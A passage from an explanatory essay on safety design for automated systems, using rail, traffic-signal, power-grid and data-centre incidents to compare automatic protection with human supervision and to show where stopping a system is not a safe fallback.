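A protection system can protect people better than a supervisor does, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the driving system makes a dangerous error once per 10,000 hours. A supervisor who catches half of these errors reduces the accident rate to one per 20,000 hours. A protection system that misses only one error in 1,000 reduces it to one per 10 million hours, provided the two systems fail independently.

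If just 1 per cent of the dangerous errors come from a fault that disables both systems, the accident rate rises to about one per 900,000 hours, and shared faults cause roughly nine-tenths of the accidents. Fort Totten had such a fault, because automatic driving and collision protection depended on the same track circuits.

A system can stop safely only if it has a state in which it can do no further harm, and equipment that puts it in that state even when something breaks. Power or air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so the brakes apply if it is lost. Designers also try to make the train stop when a control signal is lost. In Yokohama in June 2019, a driverless train left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had prevented the command to reverse from reaching the motors, which kept their previous setting. The train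 would have stayed where it was if its motors had needed a valid direction signal to run. The operator used drivers for nearly three months while it corrected the design.

Traffic signals already have a similar safeguard against their most dangerous failure. In the United States, a separate device in the roadside cabinet, called a conflict monitor, checks the lamps and switches the junction to flashing lights if roads that cross both get a green, so nobody has to watch for this. But the monitor does not detect a poor division of green time, so a human still has to find the undercounting detector. It makes sense for equipment to handle the dangerous failures that need a response in a fraction of a second, and for engineers to handle those that develop over hours.

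### Where stopping is not safe

Article 14 calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, but not every system has a safe state to halt in. Even a metro train should sometimes keep moving, because passengers are usually safer in a tunnel fire if the train can reach the next station. In the Daegu subway fire of 2003 in South Korea, a second train stopped beside a burning one and could not leave because an automatic fire-safety system cut the power. About 190 people died, most of them on the second train.

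On a fast road, a car that brakes to a halt in its lane becomes an obstacle, like the stationary Honda in San Antonio. A system that relies on the driver to take over therefore needs a fallback in case the driver doesn't respond, preferably reaching the hard shoulder. To do that, it must keep steering and monitoring traffic even though part of it may have failed. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so it must carry enough spare equipment to keep flying until it can land.

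Some infrastructure causes harm when it stops. Servers keep producing heat after the cooling plant shuts down, and a hospital still needs electricity and water when their supply fails. Disconnecting an overloaded power line protects the line but pushes its current onto others, which may then overload too, as happened on a large scale in August 2003. At a busy junction, switching the traffic lights to flashing prevents conflicting greens but may create long queues and leave pedestrians to find their own gaps in the traffic.

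These systems need a simpler fallback that keeps the service running. Google's operators could return a cooling plant to its rule-based controls, and a traffic agency can return a junction to a fixed plan. If the switch has to happen within seconds, the equipment should make it automatically, using sensors unaffected by the fault. A person can then do the slower work of diagnosing the fault and deciding when to switch back. The fallback has to last until that work is done, so an agency whose only signal engineer is three hours' drive away needs a plan that can cope with at least three hours of traffic.
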